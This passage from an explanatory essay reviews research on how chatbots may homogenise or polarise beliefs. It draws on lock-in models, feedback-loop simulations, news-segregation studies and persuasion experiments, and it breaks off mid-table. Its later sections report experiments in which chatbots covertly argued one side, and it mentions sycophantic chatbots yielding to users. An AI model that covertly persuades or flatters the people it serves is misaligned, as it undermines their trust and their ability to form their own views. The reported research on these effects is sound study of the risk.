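This collapse isn't inevitable, since people who quickly learned what each kind of draw was worth kept much more of the curve. The loss kept growing only if each generation took the previous generation's picture for the whole of knowledge. The results also depend heavily on how narrow the AI is. In the main simulation, its draws came from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve. Widening that range to two standard deviations left very little effect. Nobody knows which range is closer to that of real chatbots, although the finding that GPT-5's claims were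 only about 16% less diverse than Google results may support the wider one.

AI does harm in Peterson's simulation because it is narrow, but accurate AI might also do harm. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models a community in which people who work something out for themselves add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them good advice about their own situation, they make less effort, and that contribution disappears. According to a summary from MIT, modestly accurate AI can be a net benefit in this model, while very accurate AI makes people worse off. Once general knowledge falls below a certain level, people have less reason to learn, so that knowledge falls further. Competition between providers probably wouldn't prevent this, because every good chatbot would save people the same effort.

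Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied how a community might become permanently convinced of something false. In their mathematical model, each person makes their own observations of some quantity, such as how much a rent cap reduces building. An AI system learns from everyone's beliefs, and everyone learns from the AI. A tenant treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what she told it earlier. She therefore counts her own opinion twice, becomes more confident, and passes that confidence back to the chatbot. The community is certain to lock in to a false belief if

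n × a × b > 1

where n is the number of users, a is how much the AI trusts each user, and b is how much each user trusts the AI. Otherwise, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4, and the community locks in. With trust of 0.05, it is 0.25. A chatbot with millions of users might seem bound to pass the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

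The formula partly supports the idea that several models are protective. If the 100 users with trust of 0.2 were divided equally among five models, the product for each would be 0.8, and nobody would lock in. But a model with fewer users might learn more from each, which would cancel the benefit. Each of the five groups might then become certain of a different falsehood.

The evidence that lock-in happens is thin. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 AI agents with a shared adviser that summarized their beliefs, and the agents' opinions on all four topics gathered near one extreme. But the agents had been told how much to trust the adviser, and people may behave differently. The researchers also analysed about 838,000 conversations between users and OpenAI's models. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages took a downward turn after each of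 three model updates. Over the whole period, though, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, the decline was significant on only two of six measures. People can also change what they ask about without changing what they believe. The researchers themselves call the evidence early-stage.

### Models that learn from their own users

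Models can specialize without any company planning it. *Competing AI* found this in simulations of prediction programs that learned only from the users who chose them. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) gives the example of two language models, one better at creative tasks and the other at homework. Each may attract more of the requests it already handles well and then learn from them.

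Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, describe how this can become a trap, because a model can't improve for people who never use it, and they won't use it until it improves. They proved that if people follow fixed loyalties at least half of the time, a model can serve the public as a whole arbitrarily badly, even when a model that would serve everyone well is possible. They propose that models learn partly from competing models' answers, which works if enough of those models are good. Learning from other models' answers, which drives the text loop, can therefore also weaken the audience loop.

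Törnberg and colleagues tested whether political feedback can push language models apart. They started with two copies of the same model and 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. The model wrote eight answers to each question. Fifty simulated users each picked a best and a worst answer, based on how popular the options were with their party in Pew surveys. These users were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. Further training made each copy more likely to give the answers its users preferred.

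The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions with large partisan gaps. Averaged over five runs, the copies gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions for a small Qwen model, 20.6% for GPT-OSS and 12.1% for Mistral. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the team didn't train pairs of copies on the same mixture of users for comparison. But in every run, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that Democrats liked more, which chance can't easily explain. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions.

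Feedback on one subject could also change answers on another. The two Qwen copies still differed on 39.8% of questions about policy areas that the team had left out of the training entirely. The effect was less consistent in Mistral and GPT-OSS. A chatbot might therefore change its position on rent caps because of how users reacted to its answers about immigration.

Pooling the feedback largely prevented the split. In a test with an even smaller Qwen model, the team gradually replaced each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole public.

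| Share of feedback from the whole public | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The direction is clear, but each figure comes from a single run, so the exact numbers may not apply to other models.

### When small differences grow

The audience loop keeps going only if users also respond to the differences between models. Törnberg and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 users and four models on a scale from −1 to +1. The users form two camps, averaging −0.4 and +0.4, which can stand for the landlords and tenants in the rent example. The models start close to 0.

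In each round, every user chooses a model. A model's appeal to a user is

appeal = −α × |x − z| + ρ

where x is the user's position, z is the model's position and α is how much users care about political fit. The bonus ρ applies only to the model the user chose last time. The probability of choosing a model is exp(appeal) for that model, divided by the sum of exp(appeal) for all the models. Each model then adjusts to its own users:

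new z = z + η × (f − z) − λ × z

Here f is the average feedback from the model's users, which is their average position plus noise. The number η sets how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and λ sets how strongly it returns to a neutral position that all the models share.

A model therefore moves outwards only if its users are far enough beyond it to overcome the pull back to neutral. Suppose there are two models, and 60% of each camp chooses the one closer to its views, which is about what the paid task in the model-choice experiment implies. The model most tenants choose then has an audience of 60% tenants and 40% landlords, with an average position of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. With the study's main settings, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, that audience would draw the model outwards from 0.05 to 0.051. If the model started at 0.1, it would already be further out than its audience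 and would move back to 0.098.

So the same choices by users can lead to growing or shrinking differences, depending on how far apart the models were to begin with. A general condition follows from the equations if everyone stands at their camp's average and the models are close to 0. Two models at −z and +z then attract audiences whose averages are about −0.4αz and +0.4αz, and the differences grow if

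0.4 × α > 1 + λ/η

With the main settings, α has to be above 3 for differences to grow. The experiment's results imply an α of about 2 if participants saw the models at −0.1 and +0.1, and about 4 if they saw them at −0.05 and +0.05. Nobody measured where participants saw them. In their full simulations, Törnberg and colleagues likewise found that differences grew under some plausible assumptions but not others.

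When the differences did grow, models that began slightly to one side almost always stayed there, so a provider could end up with a partisan product unintentionally. Shuffling the feedback among the models, or giving them all the same pooled feedback, largely removed the effect. A stronger pull back to neutral weakened it, and users' habit of returning to the same model strengthened it.

Even if all tenants used one model and all landlords the other, the models would diverge only to about +0.33 and −0.33, because each moves only towards the average of its users. As in the earlier arithmetic, chatbots more moderate than their users can't widen the gap between the camps. The simulated users also never change their minds, so the simulation shows how models might diverge but not what would happen to beliefs.

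### Which loop is likely to be stronger

Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in their evidence. They chose the 90/10 audiences as a stress test, not as an estimate of today's market, and a 60/40 audience would be only a quarter as far from an even split. Their simulated users always followed the most popular view in their party, while real Democrats and Republicans often disagree among themselves. They haven't shown that providers train deployed models this way, and providers disclose little about how they use feedback. They also didn't test whether people would notice the differences this training produced or choose a model because of them.

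Pooling would also be harder in practice than in a simulation. A company can balance feedback from its own users, but it can't easily include people who use a rival's chatbot. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common standards and independent audits, but admit that companies have reasons to protect their data and please their existing customers. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences the shared feedback should represent.

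Even successful pooling could have drawbacks. *Competition over data* (2022) found that when competing prediction services could buy extra user data, they became more alike. Users could then get worse predictions even though each service had improved, because they had less variety to choose from. If every model learns from the same people and those people trust the models, pooling may also create something closer to the single loop in which Qiu and colleagues expect lock-in.

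The two loops could easily operate at the same time, because shared text mostly affects the facts and arguments a model can draw on, while feedback can change which side it takes. Tenants and landlords would then stay divided, and each group would have fewer ideas to work with.

Which loop is stronger depends largely on facts that only the providers know. The text loop requires a lot of model-written text in the training data, and it weakens if providers keep adding fresh human text, especially text their rivals don't have. The audience loop requires providers to train on their own users' reactions. It would be much weaker if providers mainly used paid raters with similar instructions, or if their written rules for the model kept its political answers fixed. The politics of the people who give feedback also matters more than the politics of all users, and the two may differ if few people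 rate answers.

The public evidence fits convergence better, since models already give very similar answers to open-ended questions and users seem to divide only modestly between models by politics. But training on the same web text could produce similar answers without any feedback loop, so the best test would be to follow the same providers' models through several updates. If feedback from each model's own users is the stronger influence, the models' political differences should grow and increasingly match their users' politics. Grok's move to the right looks like an example, but it may owe more to the changes Elon Musk promised than to users' preferences.

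## What news research found about meeting opposing views

If chatbots drift apart politically, they will resemble the news media, where people have long been able to choose between outlets with different politics. Researchers know much more about news audiences than about chatbot users. They have measured how far a wide choice of outlets separates liberals from conservatives. In large experiments, they have also changed what people read or watched and then surveyed their opinions.

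### Whether a wider choice splits the audience

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2001 that the internet would let liberals read mostly liberals and conservatives mostly conservatives. Researchers call this preference for congenial sources selective exposure. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, tested the warning with 2009 data on the audiences of 119 news and opinion websites, using a measure from research on racial segregation. They gave each outlet a score, which was the percentage of conservatives among those of its users who called themselves either conservative or liberal. A person's conservative exposure is the average score of the outlets they use. Then

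isolation index = average exposure of conservatives − average exposure of liberals

If conservatives visited only foxnews.com and liberals visited only nytimes.com, the index would be 100. If everyone got all their news from cnn.com, it would be 0. In fact, the average conservative's exposure was 60.6% and the average liberal's was 53.1%, so the index for online news was 7.5.

| Source of news or contact | Isolation index |
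|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 1.8 |
| Cable television | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| People at work | 16.8 |
| Neighbours | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

The internet separated people more than most older media did, but much less than their friendships did. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that without it, the index for all news media together would have been 3.8 instead of 4.9. The difference was small partly because most people went to a few large, fairly centrist sites, and partly because visitors to extreme sites tended to read widely. For example, people who visited the site of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have also visited nytimes.com.

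The index can also be applied to the choice between chatbots. Suppose two chatbots are equally popular, everyone uses just one, and 60% of each camp picks the one closer to its views, roughly as in the experiment on choosing AI systems. Tenants then make up 60% of one audience and 40% of the other. The average tenant uses a chatbot whose audience is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52% tenants, and the average landlord uses one whose audience is 48% tenants. The index is therefore 52 − 48 = 4, about the same as for local newspapers.

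But an average can hide a small, very isolated group. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, looked for such a group in records from 2016 to 2019 from the audience-measurement company Nielsen. In an average month, the records tracked the television viewing of about 85,000 Americans and the web browsing of about 60,000. The researchers counted someone as segregated in a given month if at least half of their news time went to outlets on one political side. By this definition, about 17% of Americans were segregated through television and about 4% through the web.

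The television figure depends partly on counting CNN as left-leaning. Without CNN, the share of Americans segregated on the left falls from 8.7% to 3.6%, while the share on the right stays at 8.4%.

Most people didn't stay segregated for long. Six months later, about a quarter of the segregated television viewers and about one in 20 of the segregated web users were still segregated. Some of the others may only have dropped from just above half to just below it, so these figures probably exaggerate the change in people's habits. Even so, they suggest that only about 4% of Americans were in a lasting echo chamber on television.

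This minority matters more than its size suggests because it watches so much news. People with the three most partisan television diets made up 21% of the population but accounted for 64% of the minutes Americans spent watching television news. Those who mainly watched MSNBC, a left-leaning cable channel, watched nearly two hours of news a day, compared with about 21 minutes for those who mainly watched broadcast network news.

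Television had a more divided audience than the web, even though it offers only a handful of sources and the web offers thousands. These results don't fit the idea that more choice means more division. Muise and colleagues suggest that a channel, once chosen, works like a default that takes effort to change. They couldn't test this against other explanations, such as stronger loyalty to television brands. Their records also left out smartphones and news read directly on social media.

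### Segregated news that few people see

Social media seems more segregated than the open web. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) analysed the news that 208 million American Facebook users could have seen around the 2020 election. Segregation was high in the posts available to users, higher in the posts Facebook showed them, and highest in those they engaged with. Only conservatives read the news in one large part of the network, which had no liberal equivalent and contained most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checking partners had identified as false.

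Researchers disagree about whether Facebook's ranking of posts made segregation worse. In a letter to the journal, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023) pointed out that ranking increased segregation when the study's researchers compared whole websites, but made no meaningful difference overall when they compared individual web pages. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that, in the data on individual web pages, ranking increased segregation for posts by friends and by organizations' Facebook pages but greatly decreased it for posts in groups.

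Both sides accept that comparing whole websites understates segregation, because liberals and conservatives can read different articles on the same site, so Gentzkow and Shapiro's figures may be too low. The problem could be much worse with chatbots. If tenants and landlords all used ChatGPT, a comparison of websites would find no segregation, even if ChatGPT gave each group completely different answers.

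Most people see little political news, so high segregation in that news doesn't mean that most people live in a political bubble. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the median American user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But political posts and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

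Selective exposure can also sustain itself. A landlord who avoids a newspaper because he thinks it hates landlords won't find out from reading it whether he is right. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala combined surveys with web-browsing records and found that people were hostile to the other party's news outlets even though they rarely saw those outlets' coverage. They argue that this hostility rests partly on inaccurate stereotypes, so seeing what the outlets publish can improve people's opinion of them.

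### What happened when researchers changed people's sources

People with one-sided news diets tend to dislike the other party more. This could be because the news makes them hostile, or because hostile people choose one-sided news. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to randomly choose whose news sources to change.

The most discouraging result came from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers then offered a randomly chosen group $11 each to follow an automated account for a month. They didn't tell people beforehand that it would repost 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and non-profit groups on the opposite side. They also paid people to take weekly quizzes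 that tested whether they were reading the messages.

Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy opinions than those who didn't, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change could easily be due to chance. For Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly, the estimate was 0.60 points. The smaller estimate is safer to rely on, because the larger one is based on only 53 people and depends on assuming that the messages had no influence on anyone who read less carefully.

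Researchers call this a backfire effect, because people moved away from the views they were reading. Bail and colleagues couldn't tell what caused it. The messages came from prominent people and organizations, which tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, so Republicans may have reacted against the speakers more than their arguments. They may also have reacted to seeing more politics.

Opposing news on Facebook had a different effect. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) describes an experiment with 37,494 American Facebook users recruited in early 2018. At the end of a survey, Levy invited one randomly chosen group to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the New York Times, and another to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal. A third group got no invitation. Subscribing took one click,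 and about half of those invited did so. Levy paid nobody for subscribing, and participants were free to ignore the posts.

Many people did read news from the other side. The offer raised visits to the opposing outlets' websites by 79% over the next two weeks, though from an average of only 1.7 visits. Two months later, a second survey of 17,635 participants found that the slant of the outlets had almost no effect on their opinions about issues and politicians (0.005 standard deviations).

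Their feelings toward the parties changed slightly more. Levy asked people to rate both parties from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one was 0.58 points smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered like-minded ones. For those who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.96 points. By comparison, the same gap grew by roughly 4 to 11 points in the United States between 1996 and 2016, depending on the survey data. The largest change was in how difficult people found it to see things from a party's point of view. Levy told The Journalist's Resource that people may realize that the other side has different values or priorities but doesn't want to hurt them.

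Levy's data also help show how much one-sided news causes dislike of the other party. The effect of the news itself was only about 26% to 34% as large as the ordinary correlation between the two, so most of that correlation probably comes from hostile people choosing one-sided news. These estimates are rough, though. The benefit of opposing news over no new outlets is also less certain, because people who weren't offered new outlets were more likely to complete the second survey.

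Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested a much bigger change in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers, most of them strong conservatives, who watched an average of 14 hours of its evening programmes a week (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). The researchers offered 304 of them (*Changing the channel*, Yale Alumni Magazine) $15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September 2020. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and took quizzes to prove they had watched.

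Compared with the other Fox viewers, those who watched CNN became more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail ballots. They judged Donald Trump more critically, and more of them thought Fox wouldn't cover a mistake he had made. But according to the Columbia Journalism Review, they didn't change their party identification or their attitudes about race, climate change and policing. They trusted Trump less without trusting Joe Biden more, and liked Fox less without liking CNN more.

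Broockman and Kalla think the main cause was what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each outlet mostly reports facts that favour its own side. Fox viewers had heard almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries until they watched CNN. Two months later, most had gone back to Fox and to their old opinions. The experiment included only people willing to watch another network. No CNN viewers switched to Fox, so it is unclear whether liberals would have learned as much.

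Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, which let them change people's feeds directly. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook showed a random half of the participants fewer posts from like-minded sources. Of the participants, 23,377 completed at least one survey after the election. In the changed feeds, the share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, a smaller increase than for sources without a clear political leaning.

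None of eight measures of political attitudes changed noticeably, including affective polarization, extreme opinions and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarizes two related experiments, in which neither reducing the number of reshared posts nor showing posts in chronological order changed people's political attitudes.

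Two recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported using a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, some users saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and others saw more. Feelings toward the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among those who saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about the same amount among those who saw more.

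In a 2023 experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*Nature*, 2026). Turning the algorithm on moved users' opinions on several issues to the right, but turning it off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. Affective polarization didn't change significantly in either case.

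### Why the results differ

The four older experiments differed in several ways at once.

| Experiment | How people came to see the content | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Payment | Messages from the other side's leaders and organizations | Republicans became slightly more conservative |
| Levy | Free choice | News from opposing outlets | Slightly less dislike of the other party |
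| Broockman and Kalla | Payment | CNN instead of Fox | New beliefs about current events, which faded |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Automatic change to the feed | Fewer like-minded posts | No measurable change |

Levy suggests that payment may explain the backfire on Twitter. A conservative who gets angry at MSNBC can choose not to subscribe, but he may keep reading if he is paid to. This can't be the whole explanation, because Broockman and Kalla also paid people to follow the other side and found that they learned from it.

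The content seems a better explanation. A Fox viewer can learn something new from a news report, while an opposing politician's message is more likely to be an attack on his side. The experiment with reordered feeds on X supports this, because hostile posts worsened people's feelings within ten days. But the studies also differed in year and platform, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

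The results also depend on what researchers measure. Beliefs about recent events are probably the easiest to change, because people may have heard nothing about them before. Opinions on policy rest partly on values and loyalties that a month of news is unlikely to change. Suppose a landlord reads a newspaper popular with tenants for a month. He may learn how often tenants in his city have to move, and come to see their campaigners as worried rather than greedy, but still oppose rent caps. A survey about rent caps would show no effect, even though he could now explain the tenants' case much better.

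The size of the change matters too. The viewers who switched to CNN watched more than 20 hours of it in total. In Levy's experiment, offering people opposing outlets added only about 31 posts from those outlets to feeds of more than 2,300 posts over two weeks. The average participant in the Meta experiment saw 92 like-minded items a day instead of 143. If about 7% of those items were political, as for the median Facebook user, the change removed only three or four political items a day.

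Small doses can't fully explain the difference in results, however, because Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their sample could detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is smaller than Levy's effect of 0.03. A more likely reason is that Levy added news from the other side, while the Meta experiment mostly replaced like-minded posts with neutral ones.

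Lasting effects seem to require lasting changes in habits. The Fox viewers lost their new beliefs after they went back to Fox. Levy's participants stayed subscribed without further effort, and the effect on which news sites they visited was still detectable after twelve weeks. The effect of X's algorithm persisted in a similar way, because people kept following accounts they had found through it.

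Nobody has measured well what years of one-sided or mixed news do to people. Even testing whether a second article adds to the effect of the first would take an impractically large experiment. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their three-month study couldn't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. They also point out that showing people more like-minded content might increase polarization, even if showing them less doesn't reduce it. They didn't test this, because making people's feeds more one-sided would have raised ethical problems.

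### Tolerance and taking part in politics

The political scientist Diana Mutz studied disagreement in conversations rather than in the media. In her book *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), she reported that people who discussed politics with those who disagreed with them knew more of the reasons behind opposing views. They were also more willing to let groups they disliked exercise their civil liberties, but they were less likely to vote or take part in politics in other ways.

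Mutz gave two explanations for the lower participation. Hearing good arguments on both sides can leave people unsure what they want. People with friends or colleagues on both sides may also avoid taking a public stand because it could damage those relationships.

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, so the causes could run the other way. Tolerant people may find it easier to stay friends with those who disagree, and committed activists may prefer the company of other activists. If Mutz is right, though, contact with opposing views can make people less likely to take part in politics. A tenant who understands her landlord's problems may decide not to go to the council meeting on rent caps, while people who have heard only one side go. Partisan audiences already have considerable influence on elections. Muise and colleagues estimate that segregated television viewers cast about 16% of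 the votes in the 2020 presidential election, assuming that they voted slightly more often than other people.

### What may carry over to chatbots

None of these studies involved chatbots, so any lesson about chatbots is an inference. Chatbots differ from social media and television in ways that could make opposing views easier or harder to accept.

Backfire is probably less likely with a chatbot because it answers in private, usually in a calm tone, and seldom carries a party label. A landlord who asks one for the best case for rent caps has chosen to hear it, and he gets the arguments without insults from a rival politician or an audience watching whether he concedes a point. These advantages would shrink if chatbots developed stronger political reputations, as the different reactions of Republicans and Democrats to fact-checks from Grok suggest.

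A chatbot's omissions may matter more than the side it takes. Fox viewers learned from CNN because the two networks left out different facts. A second chatbot would help in the same way only if it supplied something the first omitted. Since models tend to give similar arguments, switching from ChatGPT to Claude may teach the landlord much less than switching from Fox to CNN would, even if the two chatbots lean different ways.

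One conversation with a second chatbot would probably have little lasting effect. It is a much smaller change than a month of watching CNN, and most people would then return to their usual chatbot, as the Fox viewers returned to Fox. Levy's results suggest that people will read opposing views that appear in places they already visit. If a provider included the other side's best argument in ordinary answers, that might therefore do more than advising people to consult several chatbots, which takes effort each time.

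The chatbot market looks more like television than the web in that a few products have most of the audience and most people habitually use one of them. If chatbots with clearly different politics became popular, they could attract loyal partisan audiences even if most users remained spread across the market. These audiences might be small but include many of the people who ask most about politics. An average such as the isolation index would then understate how divided the market was, so researchers would need to follow the heaviest users separately.

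Mutz's explanations for low participation would probably apply only partly to chatbots. A private conversation with a chatbot can't damage a friendship, so it gives the tenant no social reason to stay silent. But a balanced answer could still leave her unsure what she thinks about rent caps. Her uncertainty may be reasonable if the evidence is mixed, but if many people became unsure, only the most convinced would keep writing to the council.

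The biggest difference is that a chatbot can respond to one person's doubts, as Dan Williams pointed out. This might make it more persuasive to the landlord than any newspaper. But he can also avoid being persuaded by objecting until a sycophantic chatbot agrees with him.

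## Studies of what AI models do to people's beliefs

Experiments with chatbot users can test some of these guesses. Researchers have had people write with a slanted model, argue with one or use one to check headlines, and then asked about their opinions. Most of these studies measure how a single session changes each person's opinions, and far fewer measure whether people's beliefs become more or less alike.

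### When the model has a slant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that people who wrote with a model that favoured one side of an issue moved towards that side, both in their text and in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* by several of the same researchers, reports two more experiments with 2,582 people in total.

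In the first of two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Afterwards, the people with the assistant favoured testing more than those who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less.

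The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Those who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, and those who wrote without it didn't move. Most users thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced. Warning them about its bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

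Warnings seem to work better in conversations than in co-writing. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a general warning helped protect people who were about to talk with a model that would try to change their minds. People may find it easier to resist an argument from someone else than one that is becoming part of their own writing. Naaman says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

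Nobody knows yet why co-writing changes opinions. People may adjust their views to fit what they have written, or the assistant's arguments may be fresh in their minds when they answer the survey. If the second explanation is right, the effect probably fades quickly, but the experiments measured only short-term changes.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. They didn't tell participants about the slant. Each person discussed two fairly obscure topics, one that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, and one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage.

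On the liberal topics, the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger shift to the right compared with the neutral version, among both Democrats and Republicans. On the conservative topics, the liberal version cut those odds by more than half in both parties. Participants also played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 points.

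The results also suggest that the gap between the parties would grow if Democrats used the liberal version and Republicans used the conservative one. On the conservative topics, the liberal version moved Democrats left compared with the neutral version, while the conservative version had no clear effect on Republicans. On the liberal topics, the conservative version moved Republicans right, and the liberal version had no effect on Democrats. This pattern is uncertain because only about 50 people from each party used each version.

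A neutral model may also shift people's opinions. In Fisher and colleagues' study, the neutral version moved people from both parties to the left on the liberal topics. If everyone used it, the public would shift in one direction without any provider intending it.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject that people wrote about or discussed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose the subject themselves. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.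 The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.49 points. On the rent example's scale of −1 to +1, these shifts would be 0.025 and 0.245. The example assumed that the average tenant moves 0.12 after reading a central chatbot's answer, which is about half the effect of the open conversation and five times the effect of the hidden campaign.

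Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because people rarely encountered it. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The brief mentions also seem to have been weak. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings to mention basic income got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. People who had the persuasive version also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

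This is good evidence that a provider can't easily change the public's mind about a subject people seldom raise, but weaker evidence about slanted answers to questions people do ask. Earlier in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a more positive account and others a balanced one. The positive account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the hidden campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A landlord who asks about rent caps is in a similar position to these participants, because rent caps are the topic of his conversation.

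### What ordinary models do to the spread of opinion

Most chatbots aren't instructed to persuade anyone. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as voting, energy and taxes, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts.

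On average, the chatbots moved opinions in similar directions to the polls, but they didn't make people's opinions more alike. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the conversations but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). The increase in spread wasn't clearly larger than among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07), so it may have had nothing to do with the discussion. Still, the result doesn't support the fear that a single conversation makes opinions more uniform.

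Hewitt and colleagues also found no significant overall differences among the six models' effects on opinion. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which giving people different chatbots at random preserved very little variety. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to detect small differences. Models may also differ more when used to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) randomly assigned people to persuasive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. Velez and colleagues report that the Claude models in that study tended to be the most persuasive.

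A model's position can also change during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed a debate motion with a chatbot that took the opposite side. The chatbot's position changed by 1.2 points. The participants' opinions changed by only 0.12 points more than those of people who just read statements, which wasn't a significant difference. The gap between the person's and the chatbot's positions shrank by about half, and in most conversations the chatbot's position changed more than the person's.

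### Whether people listen to a chatbot from the other side

For factual claims, the evidence is fairly encouraging. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning sites and principles. Both also had to consult independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. The researchers showed people examples of the outlets each bot used, such as Mother Jones or Breitbart, but never labelled the bots liberal or conservative.

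In the first study, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, then checked four with each bot and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one bot to check all eight. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

| Headline and verdict | Both bots assigned | Bot chosen by the user |
|---|---|---|
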